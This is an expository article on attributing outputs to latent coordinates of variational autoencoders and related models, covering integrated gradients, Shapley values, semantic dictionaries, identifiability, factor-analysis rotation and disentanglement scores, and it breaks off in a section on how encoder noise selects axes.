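# What latent coordinates mean: attribution and semantic dictionaries in variational autoencoders and similar models

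## What does it mean to attribute an output to a latent coordinate?

A latent variable model treats each item of data $x$, such as a photograph or a recording of a heartbeat, as generated from a vector $z$ of unmeasured numbers. The item may contain thousands of measurements, but $z$ is much shorter. Its entries, $z_1$, $z_2$ and so on, are the latent coordinates. Principal component analysis, which summarises a table of measurements by a few weighted sums, is an old, linear example. Newer models put a neural network between $z$ and $x$, so a few coordinates can describe handwriting or faces, but it is much harder to tell what any one of them does.

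Attribution divides the credit for an output among the variables the model used to compute it. For a latent variable model, it yields statements such as "$z_7$ contributed +0.8". The arithmetic behind such a statement is well understood, but it does not establish what $z_7$ stands for.

### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), the main model in this subject. In this model, each data point $x$ arises in two steps. First $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior, and then $x$ is drawn from a distribution that depends on $z$. The prior is usually the standard Gaussian $N(0, I)$, under which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network called the decoder computes the second step, and $D(z)$ denotes its output. Another network, the encoder,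 takes $x$ and returns a bell curve for each coordinate, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which covers the values of $z_i$ that could plausibly have produced $x$.

Training adjusts both networks together. For each $x$ the algorithm draws random noise $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian, sets $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$, decodes the result and computes a loss:

$$\text{loss}(x) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right)}_{\text{KL penalty}}$$

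Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(x|z)$ the decoder's. The first term measures how badly the decoder reproduces $x$, on average, from samples of $z$. For a decoder with Gaussian noise of fixed size, it amounts to squared error. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. It is zero for a coordinate with $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$, because the encoder's distribution then matches the prior. It grows as the encoder specifies the coordinate more precisely. For example, $\mu_i = 2$ with $\sigma_i = 0.1$ gives a divergence of about 3.8 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Training therefore tends to use a coordinate only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Neither term refers to age, size, colour or any other property a person could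 name.

### Credit for what?

Attributing an output to a latent coordinate $z_i$ means estimating how much $z_i$ contributed to the decoded output $D(z)$. Attribution methods divide a single number among the latent coordinates, but a decoded image consists of thousands of numbers. The analyst must therefore first choose a single quantity to explain, such as the brightness of a pixel or the height of a peak in a heart trace.

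One can also ask how much $z_i$ contributed to a prediction that another model makes from the latent vector. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) trained a variant of the VAE on 1,169,387 electrocardiograms from 189,542 patients. With a second collection of 2.2 million recordings added, the model used 80 coordinates, counting those whose KL penalty exceeded 0.1 nats. The team also fed latent coordinates to models that predicted a patient's age, sex and risk of death within five years.

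The same mathematics applies to both questions. Let $h(z)$ be the single number we want to explain, whether decoded or predicted. If a classifier $f$ takes ordinary data rather than $z$ as input, we can decode $z$ and then classify the result, so $h(z) = f(D(z))$. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) uses this construction to explain image classifiers through the coordinates of a separately trained VAE.

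### Four ways to divide the credit

The simplest formula multiplies the value of the coordinate by the gradient, the rate at which $h$ changes as the coordinate changes:

$$z_i \, \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the coordinate's value generalises a habit from linear models, where analysts multiply each coefficient by its variable's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how this can fail. Suppose a function of one variable rises from 0 at $z = 0$ to 1 at $z = 1$ and then stays flat. At $z = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the formula gives $z$ no credit, although $z$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

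Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a reference point $z'$, the baseline, to the actual $z$:

$$(z_i - z'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h\left(z' + \alpha (z - z')\right)}{\partial z_i} \, d\alpha$$

The credits then add up exactly to $h(z) - h(z')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral to within about 5%. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extended the method to the hidden units inside a network, so an analyst can credit an intermediate layer for the effect of a change in $x$. Researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replaced it with four corrected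 versions.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they share out the earnings of a team. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the coordinates in the set $S$ keep their actual values and the remaining ones sit at the baseline. With $n$ coordinates in all, the credit of $z_i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

which is the change that $z_i$ makes when it joins, averaged over every order in which the coordinates could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularised the approach under the name SHAP. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ subsets. That is easy for ten coordinates and out of reach for 80, so software usually estimates it.

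A variable's Shapley value also depends on how the analyst makes variables absent. The analyst can replace absent variables with baseline values, as above, or average the model's output over the values they usually take given the variables that are present. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applied the second method to a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten input variables, and all seven still received credit. A latent coordinate that a predictor never uses could likewise receive credit if it is correlated with one that the predictor does use.

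The last method replaces one coordinate by a new value $c$, leaves the others alone, and records the difference:

$$\Delta_i = h(z) - h(z_1, \ldots, z_{i-1}, c, z_{i+1}, \ldots, z_n)$$

This is an experiment on the model. Repeating it over a range of values of $c$ and decoding each result gives a latent traversal, a strip of pictures that shows what changes. But the differences for separate coordinates need not sum to a meaningful total.

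Suppose a linear model computes a patient's risk score as $h(z) = 1.5 - 0.6 z_2 + 0.4 z_7$, and the encoder gives $z_2 = 0.5$ and $z_7 = 2$. The score is 2.0, compared with 1.5 at the baseline $z = 0$. All four methods credit $z_2$ with −0.3 and $z_7$ with +0.8, which add up to the difference of 0.5. The methods' credits can differ when $h$ is not linear. For $h(z) = \min(z_1, z_2)$ at $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 3$, with the same baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1 and the credits are as follows:

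| Method | Linear model: $z_2$, $z_7$ | Minimum: $z_1$, $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value times gradient | −0.3, +0.8 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.3, +0.8 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | −0.3, +0.8 | ½, ½ |
| Replacing one coordinate by zero | −0.3, +0.8 | 1, 1 |

All three answers are valid. Integrated gradients gives credit to the coordinate that limits the output along the integration path, Shapley values give credit to both coordinates because each is useless without the other, and replacement shows that losing either one would bring the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and acknowledge that choosing between the first two answers is somewhat subjective.

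The agreement in the linear column is one reason to keep $h$ linear, but doing so can reduce accuracy. In the electrocardiogram study, with a 51-coordinate version of the model, a linear predictor's estimates of patients' ages were off by 10.1 years on average, and a neural network's by 8.5.

### The trouble with zero

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values require the user to choose a baseline, while value times gradient leaves the choice implicit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that, for linear models, coefficient times value compares the actual value with zero. The attribution can then depend on how a feature is coded. In the paper's example, a model takes height, weight and gender, and the prediction being explained is for a man. With a zero baseline, his gender gets no credit if male is coded as 0,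 but −10 in an equivalent model that codes male as 1.

A black image is a natural baseline for photographs because it contains no objects, but a latent space has no equivalent. The point $z = 0$ has become the default because it is the centre of the prior and so looks neutral. But it decodes to a particular output $D(0)$, which nobody chose. If the data fall into distinct kinds, the centre may lie between them, and $D(0)$ may resemble none of them. The choice of baseline matters even in the linear example, where moving the baseline of $z_7$ from 0 to 3 changes its credit from +0.8 to −0.4 for the same patient and the same model.

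De Mijolla and colleagues fill the absent coordinates with those of other items from the dataset rather than with a single baseline. They decode the mixture and average the classifier's output over many such mixtures. The credit can then be read as a comparison between the item and the population in the dataset, but it does not show how the item differs from that population.

### The gap

So the attribution "$z_7$ contributed +0.8" can be correct but useless to a doctor, who cannot look for $z_7$ on the patient's trace, order a test for it or judge whether a value of 2 is worrying. Similarly, an engineer whose model attributes a material's weakness to $z_7$ does not know which manufacturing step to change.

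Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, encoded small patches of a microscope image of a lead titanate film with a VAE of ten coordinates plus a rotation angle, then used SHAP to see which coordinates predicted the film's electrical behaviour. They write that interpreting latent variables directly "remains a significant challenge". For one property, the bias voltage, the coordinates with the most credit had values that changed slowly across the film, and the team linked these coordinates to regions of opposite electric polarisation. They reached this physical interpretation by mapping the coordinates back onto the film, and could not have reached it from the SHAP values alone. Another structural feature was spread over several coordinates, and the analysis of it remained unclear.

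The problem also arises outside VAEs. Prity, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Incomplete Multimodal Data in ASD Diagnosis*, built an autism classifier that merges brain scans and behavioural scores into 128 latent numbers. They compute SHAP values on those numbers and offer the results for individual patients "for clinical decision support". The latent numbers have no names, so the researchers label each of the most important ones with the clinical feature that correlates with it most strongly. That correlation is weak evidence of what the number means, because a number that correlates with one behavioural score can also correlate with age, scanner type and several other scores, which the label omits.

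The same formulas become informative when the coordinates have reliable names. De Mijolla and colleagues tested their method on synthetic images of simple shapes, with a classifier that counted white pixels in the top half of the picture. The method correctly attributed the output mostly to the coordinates for vertical position and size, and little to those for shape, orientation and horizontal position. The explanation was worse on handwritten digits, where one coordinate mixed the thickness of the stroke with the size of the hole. *Latent SHAP* (2022) instead learns a one-way mapping from a model's variables to a separate set that people understand, which someone must supply in advance. It then states the explanation in terms of that second set.

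### The semantic dictionary

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "semantic dictionary" in a study of GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each neuron in the network's hidden layers responds to an image with a number, called its activation. A semantic dictionary pairs each neuron's activation with a visualisation of that neuron, which is an image optimised by computer to activate it strongly, and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. The reader sees something like a floppy ear or a dog's snout where a table of activations would list an index and a value. Olah and colleagues chose pictures because they thought that words lose information.

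With the dictionary, they could use attribution to ask whether the floppy-ear detector had helped the network to label a photograph "Labrador retriever". They used value times gradient, the simplest of the four formulas, and applied it to the network's hidden layers rather than to the photograph's pixels. They remark that they could in principle have done this without a dictionary, but "it would have been unclear what the results meant".

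They introduced the idea with neurons, but it works with any basis, meaning any set of directions that together describe the activations. For a direction $u$ of length 1 in a latent space, the credit by value times gradient is $(u \cdot z)(u \cdot \nabla h)$, the amount of $u$ present in $z$ times the rate at which $h$ changes along $u$. An entry in a semantic dictionary can therefore pair a coordinate or a direction with a picture, a word or a set of examples. In a VAE, the decoder can draw the picture. Patlatzoglou and colleagues decode traversals of their coordinates into heartbeats, so that a cardiologist can see which part of the wave each coordinate alters.

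Whether such a dictionary is worth reading depends on the model. The Lucid visualisation notebook that accompanies the 2018 article warns that GoogLeNet's neurons are unusually meaningful and that the reason is unknown. It recommends other groupings, or a rotated set of axes, for networks in which ideas are more mixed. Even in GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

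## Why do latent coordinates have no fixed human meaning?

Three separate problems make it hard to write a dictionary entry for a latent coordinate. First, the coordinates may not be unique. Another model with different coordinates may describe the data equally well, in which case a coordinate such as $z_7$ is an accident of one training run. Second, even a unique coordinate may mix several factors of variation, the nameable properties, such as size or colour, that vary across the data. Third, even a coordinate that follows one factor exactly comes without a name. Collecting more data of the same kind solves none of these problems.

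### Rotating the axes

Suppose a model predicts $h(z) = w \cdot z = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$ with weights $w = (1, 1)$, and the encoder outputs $z = (2, 0)$. The prediction is 2. With a zero baseline, as in the earlier linear example, the attribution to coordinate $i$ is $w_i z_i$, so the first coordinate gets 2 and the second gets 0.

Now rotate both vectors anticlockwise by the same angle. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so $w \cdot z$ stays at 2, but the credits change:

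| Rotation | $z$ | $w$ | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| 22.5° | (1.85, 0.77) | (0.54, 1.31) | 1, 1 |
| 45° | (1.41, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | 0, 2 |
| 67.5° | (0.77, 1.85) | (−0.54, 1.31) | −0.41, 2.41 |

At a rotation of 45 degrees, all the attribution has moved to the other coordinate. At 67.5 degrees, the coordinate that originally received all the attribution appears to count against the prediction.

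The rotated model also fits the data exactly as well as the original. If $R$ is the rotation, a new decoder $D'(z') = D(R^{-1}z')$ produces the old outputs from the rotated vectors. A neural decoder usually begins by multiplying $z$ by a matrix of weights, so it can absorb $R^{-1}$ by changing those weights. The prior does not change either, because the density of the standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the centre. The two models therefore give every possible dataset the same likelihood. (The training loss of a VAE can still differ between them, because some orientations suit the encoder's separate bell curves better than others.)

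### Models that no data can tell apart

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, worked out the general form of the problem. Take two models with decoders $D_a$ and $D_b$. Assume that each decoder turns different latent vectors into different outputs, and that both have the same image, meaning the set of outputs they can produce. Then every latent vector of the first model has a counterpart in the second:

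$$A(z) = D_b^{-1}\big(D_a(z)\big)$$

To compute it, decode $z$ with the first decoder, then find the vector from which the second decoder would produce the same output.

Two models whose decoders share an image are equivalent only if the map $A$ also carries the first model's prior onto the second's. Suppose both models have one coordinate with a standard Gaussian prior, and $D_a(z) = z$ while $D_b(z) = 2z$. Both decoders can produce any number, but the second model's data have four times the variance, so a modest sample would be enough to tell which model is right. If instead $D_b(z) = -z$, then $A$ flips the sign. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, both models produce the same distribution of data, and no sample of any size could distinguish them. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a map that meets this condition an indeterminacy transformation. They prove that a model's indeterminacy transformations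 are exactly the maps that both arise from two permitted decoders and carry one permitted prior onto another. Researchers can therefore reduce the number of these transformations by restricting the decoders, the priors or both.

Some changes to the latent coordinates leave the data distribution unchanged, and the model determines which ones. With a linear decoder and a standard Gaussian prior, only rotations and reflections do. Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses a linear decoder, but it assumes that the coordinates are independent and not Gaussian, without specifying their exact distributions. These assumptions rule out rotation and leave only the order and scale of the coordinates undetermined. Neural decoders allow far more changes because they can bend the latent space as well as rotate it.

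Researchers notice the problem when they train a model twice. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, trained models from scratch on the same gene-expression data. Similar clusters of cells appeared each time, but their positions and the distances between them changed substantially. The comparison cannot separate true indeterminacy from the effects of limited data and imperfect training, but either would mislead a biologist who read meaning into the axes. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, warn that retraining after small changes to the data or settings can give "wildly different models".

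Whether this indeterminacy matters depends on what someone wants to compute. Xi and Bloem-Reddy count a computation as safe if its result stays the same under every indeterminacy transformation of the model. In the rotation example, the prediction is safe because it stays the same, but the credits change. Syrota and colleagues prove that some distances are also safe if measured through the decoder.

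The theory does not cover VAEs whose decoders ignore a coordinate. Such a decoder gives the same output for many latent vectors, which violates the assumption that different latent vectors give different outputs. Xi and Bloem-Reddy say that dropping this assumption would require a substantially different theory.

### The 2019 impossibility theorem

Replacing the Gaussian prior with one that changes under rotation does not give the latent coordinates a fixed meaning. Most other distributions do change under rotation. The corners of a uniform distribution over a square, for instance, point in new directions. Theorem 1 of *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that changing the prior does not solve the problem for disentanglement, the property that each latent coordinate responds to only one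 factor of variation. The theorem covers every factorised prior, meaning one with a density of the form $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$.

The theorem states that for any such prior with at least two coordinates, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $T$ of the latent space onto itself such that $T(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and $\partial T_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$ at almost every point. The second condition means that a change in any old coordinate changes all the new ones.

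The proof constructs such maps by passing through the Gaussian. Suppose the prior is uniform on the unit square, the first coordinate sets an object's size and the second its colour, and take the point $(0.5, 0.9)$:

1. Replace each coordinate by its rank, the share of the prior that lies below it. For a uniform prior this changes nothing.
2. Replace each rank by the standard Gaussian value with that rank, which gives $(0, 1.28)$. Across the whole prior, the points now follow a standard Gaussian.
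3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix, one that only rotates or reflects, with no zero entries. The matrix with rows $(0.6, -0.8)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$ gives $(-1.03, -0.77)$. The points still follow a standard Gaussian.
4. Undo the first two steps, which gives $(0.15, 0.22)$ and restores the uniform distribution.

Now suppose the size alone increases, from $(0.5, 0.9)$ to $(0.7, 0.9)$. Both new coordinates change, from $(0.15, 0.22)$ to $(0.24, 0.12)$, even though the colour is the same. Only the third step mixes the coordinates, and infinitely many matrices would work in that step, so there are infinitely many such maps.

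Suppose a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of some data. A second model, with latent vector $T(z)$ and a decoder that first undoes $T$, generates exactly the same data from completely entangled coordinates. A method that sees only the data must return the same representation whichever model produced them, and that representation cannot be disentangled with respect to both. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this will not surprise specialists, since Hyvärinen and Pajunen published similar results for nonlinear ICA in 1999. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which every coordinate mixes with every other.

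The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models. When an analyst assumes a narrower class, an entangled rival counts only if that class includes its decoder. If the class contains only linear decoders, the rival in the example above is excluded because its curved map produces a nonlinear decoder. This is why linear ICA can succeed despite the theorem. The theorem also proves that entangled rivals exist but does not show how often training ends up at one. Experiments are needed to measure that, such as the one in which Locatello and colleagues trained 12,000 models for the same paper.

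Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others. These biases lead training to select particular solutions, and they must suit the data for those solutions to match how the data arose. Real images may well have enough structure for this to work. Kivva and colleagues replaced the factorised prior with a mixture, which describes data that fall into clusters. They proved that, under commonly used assumptions, such models can be identifiable without labels or other side information, meaning that unlimited data would determine the latent variables up to stated harmless changes.

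### Order, sign and scale

Even methods that recover the original latent variables usually leave some ambiguity. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) presents an identifiable VAE that uses an additional observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Under the paper's conditions, the model recovers the original latent variables up to reordering and a separate transformation of each coordinate. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) defines disentangling as recovery up to these two changes.

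These remaining ambiguities are minor compared with rotation, but they affect a dictionary. Because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary, the one that tracks size may be $z_7$ in one training run and $z_3$ in the next, so an entry holds only for the trained model it was written for. Flipping a coordinate's sign also flips its weight, which leaves the credit $w_i z_i$ unchanged but reverses an entry such as "higher values mean larger objects". A nonlinear rescaling changes what counts as a large value, and so changes the credit computed by multiplying value by gradient.

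Some models fix even the order and sign of the latent coordinates. In models that Xi and Bloem-Reddy call strongly identifiable, each observation has exactly one possible latent vector. One version of the identifiable VAE achieves this by fixing the priors in advance and using data from distinct environments. Another design uses a triangular decoder, in which the first output depends only on $z_1$, the second on $z_1$ and $z_2$, and so on, and each output increases with the coordinate of the same index.

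The triangular design also shows that a unique coordinate can still mix several factors. If the first output is the brightness of one pixel, $z_1$ is a rescaled version of that brightness. It is unique, and every training run with enough data would find it. But a pixel's brightness depends on the position, size and colour of whatever is in the picture, so $z_1$ mixes all three. The analyst made the coordinate unique by choosing which pixel comes first, and that choice has nothing to do with the factors a person would want to name.

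### Factor analysis: choose a rotation, then name the factors

Psychologists faced the rotation problem long before anyone trained a VAE. To summarise test results, they developed factor analysis, which models each measurement as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus noise. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of an analyst who reduces exam results to two dimensions. Every rotation of the two axes approximates the results equally well. The analyst picks one rotation and, after looking at which questions go with each axis, might name the axes "linguistic intelligence" and "logical-mathematical intelligence". Another rotation would have given the analyst different axes to name.

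Louis Thurstone, who developed the method in the 1930s and 1940s, proposed choosing the rotation in which each measurement depends on as few factors as possible. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula in the same spirit that remains the most popular choice. Let $a_{jl}$ be the loading of measurement $j$ on factor $l$, with $q$ measurements in all. Varimax selects the rotation that maximises

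$$\sum_l \left[ \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j} a_{jl}^4 - \left( \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j} a_{jl}^2 \right)^2 \right]$$

which is the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, added up over the factors. The value is high when a factor has some large loadings and many near zero. For two measurements with loadings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ it is 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation every loading has size 0.71, and the value falls to 0.

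Varimax is an orthogonal method, which keeps the factors uncorrelated. Oblique methods let the axes tilt towards one another, so the factors can correlate, as abilities and personality traits often do. Both kinds of method reproduce the data equally well, so we can't choose between them from the data alone.

Statisticians objected to all of this because, as Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956, every rotation fits equally well when the factors are Gaussian. The statistician Cosma Shalizi later asked, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Rohe and Zeng answer with a theorem that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860, which says that among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by every rotation. They prove that if the true factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, varimax recovers them from unlimited data, up to order and sign. A factor that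 is exactly zero for more than five sixths of the cases always has such tails, so when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was indirectly checking that the rotation could be found. In Rohe and Zeng's analysis of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the points lay along clear streaks, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

This defence does not apply to a standard VAE, whose prior is the one distribution that Maxwell's theorem excludes, and it has limits even for ordinary factor analysis. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that varimax and most older methods have a bias that cannot be corrected from the data. Their formulas are smooth and treat positive and negative loadings alike, so they are flat around zero. A slight rotation away from the true axes therefore incurs almost no penalty at the loadings that should be zero, while the other loadings can shift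 the solution away from those axes. The size of the error depends on the unknown true loadings. In simulations, varimax still gave fairly accurate estimates, but their confidence intervals were unreliable at every sample size tested. Cui and colleagues propose a criterion with a sharp point at zero, which removes the bias when enough measurements depend on a single factor each. Even then, the order and scale of the factors are set by convention.

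Naming the axes can introduce errors of its own. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, invented an analyst called Tom Swift, who receives 63 metal boxes and 11 measurements of each. Five measurements contain all the information: length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound. The other six, such as volume and weight, can be calculated from them by addition and multiplication. Swift's rotated analysis finds three factors that account for about 90% of the variance, and he names them "intensity", "shortness" and "compactness". The first combines density with cost per pound, two properties that have no necessary connection. The second is called "shortness" partly because of an arbitrary sign. Length had a loading of −0.95, and with the opposite sign "length" would have been the obvious name.

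When Swift rotates four factors, three of them match thickness, length and width well, but density and cost stay merged. Armstrong notes that this solution looks better only to someone who already knows the answer. The example is deliberately hard for factor analysis, which assumes weighted sums, because a box's volume is a product. But a researcher with real data would seldom know that this assumption had failed, and Swift could not tell from the high percentage of explained variance.

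Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models of yes-or-no data in which the distribution of the factors $z$ is unknown and must also be learned. Each measurement $X_j$ equals 1 with probability $f(\beta_j + \alpha_j \cdot z)$, where $f$ is a fixed S-shaped curve, $\beta_j$ is an intercept and $\alpha_j$ is a vector of loadings. They prove that exact identifiability fails for almost every set of parameters, because a small change in the loadings or intercepts can be offset by a change in the distribution of $z$, leaving the distribution of the observed data unchanged.

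The ambiguity is tiny, however, when there are many measurements. With $p$ measurements, and under conditions such as bounded loadings, any two sets of parameters that give the same data differ by at most $C\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$ for positive constants $C$ and $c$. This bound shrinks faster than any power of $1/p$. In a numerical test with one factor and only six measurements, the largest undetectable change in the scale of the loadings was about $10^{-34}$. With three factors, the ambiguity was larger but also fell quickly.

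The exception is rotation, which Cui and Xu's bound does not cover because their measure of the difference between models ignores it. They apply the bound to a simple VAE for binary data with a learned prior, and conclude that many measurements determine its decoder up to a rotation of the latent space. In the rotation example, the credits can therefore still move from one coordinate to the other. To fix the axes, the analyst needs an additional assumption, such as sparse loadings or independent, non-Gaussian factors. The result also covers only decoders that apply a fixed curve to weighted sums, and its extension to deep decoders remains open.

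### A clean coordinate without a name

Even if one coordinate follows a single property of the data exactly, the model does not determine what to call it. For example, in photographs of identical balls at different distances, a coordinate might control how large the ball appears. "Size" and "distance" describe every picture equally well, but someone who wants to change the result might act differently depending on which label they use. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats the link between test scores and a hypothetical notion such as intelligence as a case of a familiar problem in the philosophy of science, that evidence underdetermines theories.

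A latent coordinate may not even correspond to a property of the expected kind. In 2017 the psychometrician Andrew Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the invented word "gavagai". Two factors accounted for 99% of the variance that the answers shared. When he replaced the items with pseudo-Latin filler text, a single factor explained 92%, and when he removed the text entirely, a single factor explained 98%.

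Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, studied where this structure comes from. Of 610 people who answered the "gavagai" questions, 81.3% said they had given the word a meaning, and their answers had a very different factor structure from those of the rest. In a second study, 548 people rated themselves on invented adjectives such as "cethonit" and "wirington". A factor model fitted almost perfectly, but closer analysis found three groups of respondents, who chose the middle of the scale, tended to disagree, or answered more or less at random. The apparent trait was a by-product of how people fill in forms. Arias et al. argue that researchers must test the several possible explanations for a good fit against one another before claiming to have measured anything, though they do not blame factor analysis itself.

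Names for latent coordinates are easier to defend when they come from outside the model. Cui and colleagues applied their method to 335 people's answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire, whose designers had written 60 items for each of five traits. The five factors largely matched these groups, which is a good reason to name them after the traits. But "Like to begin new things", an item written to measure openness, also depended strongly on the conscientiousness factor. Without the designers' grouping, nobody could have noticed this discrepancy, and the factors would have been identified only by number.

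## Can training alone give each coordinate one meaning?

The impossibility theorem rules out a method that disentangles every possible dataset, but a method might still work on real datasets. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several VAEs with modified losses meant to disentangle factors without labels. These models sometimes produce coordinates that each follow one factor. But the results vary widely between training runs, and an analyst without labels cannot reliably tell a good run from a bad one.

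### Penalising dependence between coordinates

The simplest proposal, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL penalty by a number β greater than 1. To see what the heavier penalty acts on, let $q(z)$ be the distribution of $z$ over the whole dataset, which we sample by picking a random item and then drawing $z$ from the encoder's distribution for it. The average KL penalty splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{mismatch with the prior}}$$

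Mutual information measures how much information $z$ carries about $x$. Total correlation is zero only when the coordinates are independent across the dataset. For two jointly Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, the total correlation is $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.8^2)$, or 0.51 nats. The last part compares each coordinate's overall distribution with a Gaussian.

The β-VAE penalises all three parts more heavily, including the information the decoder needs, so its reconstructions tend to be blurry. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE increase the penalty only on the total correlation. FactorVAE estimates it with a second network, trained to distinguish real latent vectors from ones whose coordinates were shuffled independently, while β-TCVAE estimates it from each batch of samples. DIP-VAE uses a simpler penalty on the covariances between coordinates. Its first version applies the penalty to the encoder's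 means and its second to the sampled values.

Independence alone cannot fix the axes, however. If $q(z)$ is a standard Gaussian, the total correlation is zero under every rotation. Normalising flows are invertible networks that turn data into Gaussian noise. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) notes that their training loss contains the same total-correlation term, yet standard flows do not disentangle.

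### Two scores that need labels

Researchers usually compare methods by scores, of which two are especially common. The DCI disentanglement score ("DCI" below) starts from a model that predicts the true factors from the latent coordinates. For each coordinate, it takes the coordinate's importance for each of the $K$ factors and scales these values to add up to 1. If $P_{ik}$ is the share for coordinate $i$ and factor $k$, the coordinate scores

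$$1 + \frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k P_{ik}\log P_{ik}$$

which is 1 if it matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The final score is an average over coordinates, weighted by their total importance. The mutual information gap (MIG) starts from the factors instead. For each factor, it takes the coordinate that reveals most about the factor and the runner-up, subtracts the second amount of information from the first, and divides by the factor's entropy. It then averages over the factors.

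The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose the data have two independent yes-or-no factors, "large" and "red". If one coordinate takes four values, one for each combination, and the others carry no information, MIG is 1 and DCI is 0. If two coordinates each copy "large" and two more each copy "red", DCI is 1 and MIG is 0. The first model makes a worse semantic dictionary because its only useful coordinate has two meanings, while the second just has duplicate entries. Something like the second case occurs in practice. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports DIP-VAE models that scored 0.87 on DCI and 0.09 on MIG for the same images.

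Computing either score requires the true factor values for many images, so most experiments use synthetic data such as dSprites or 3DShapes. The dSprites dataset has 737,280 black-and-white images that vary in shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. 3DShapes has 480,000 coloured scenes that vary in six factors. A high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a model will do as well on medical scans, for which nobody has a complete list of factors.

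### How the encoder's noise selects the axes

The best argument that training can help is based on the independent noise that an ordinary VAE's encoder adds to each coordinate. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) showed that this design choice breaks the rotational symmetry of the latent space. They assume engineers made the choice for computational convenience.

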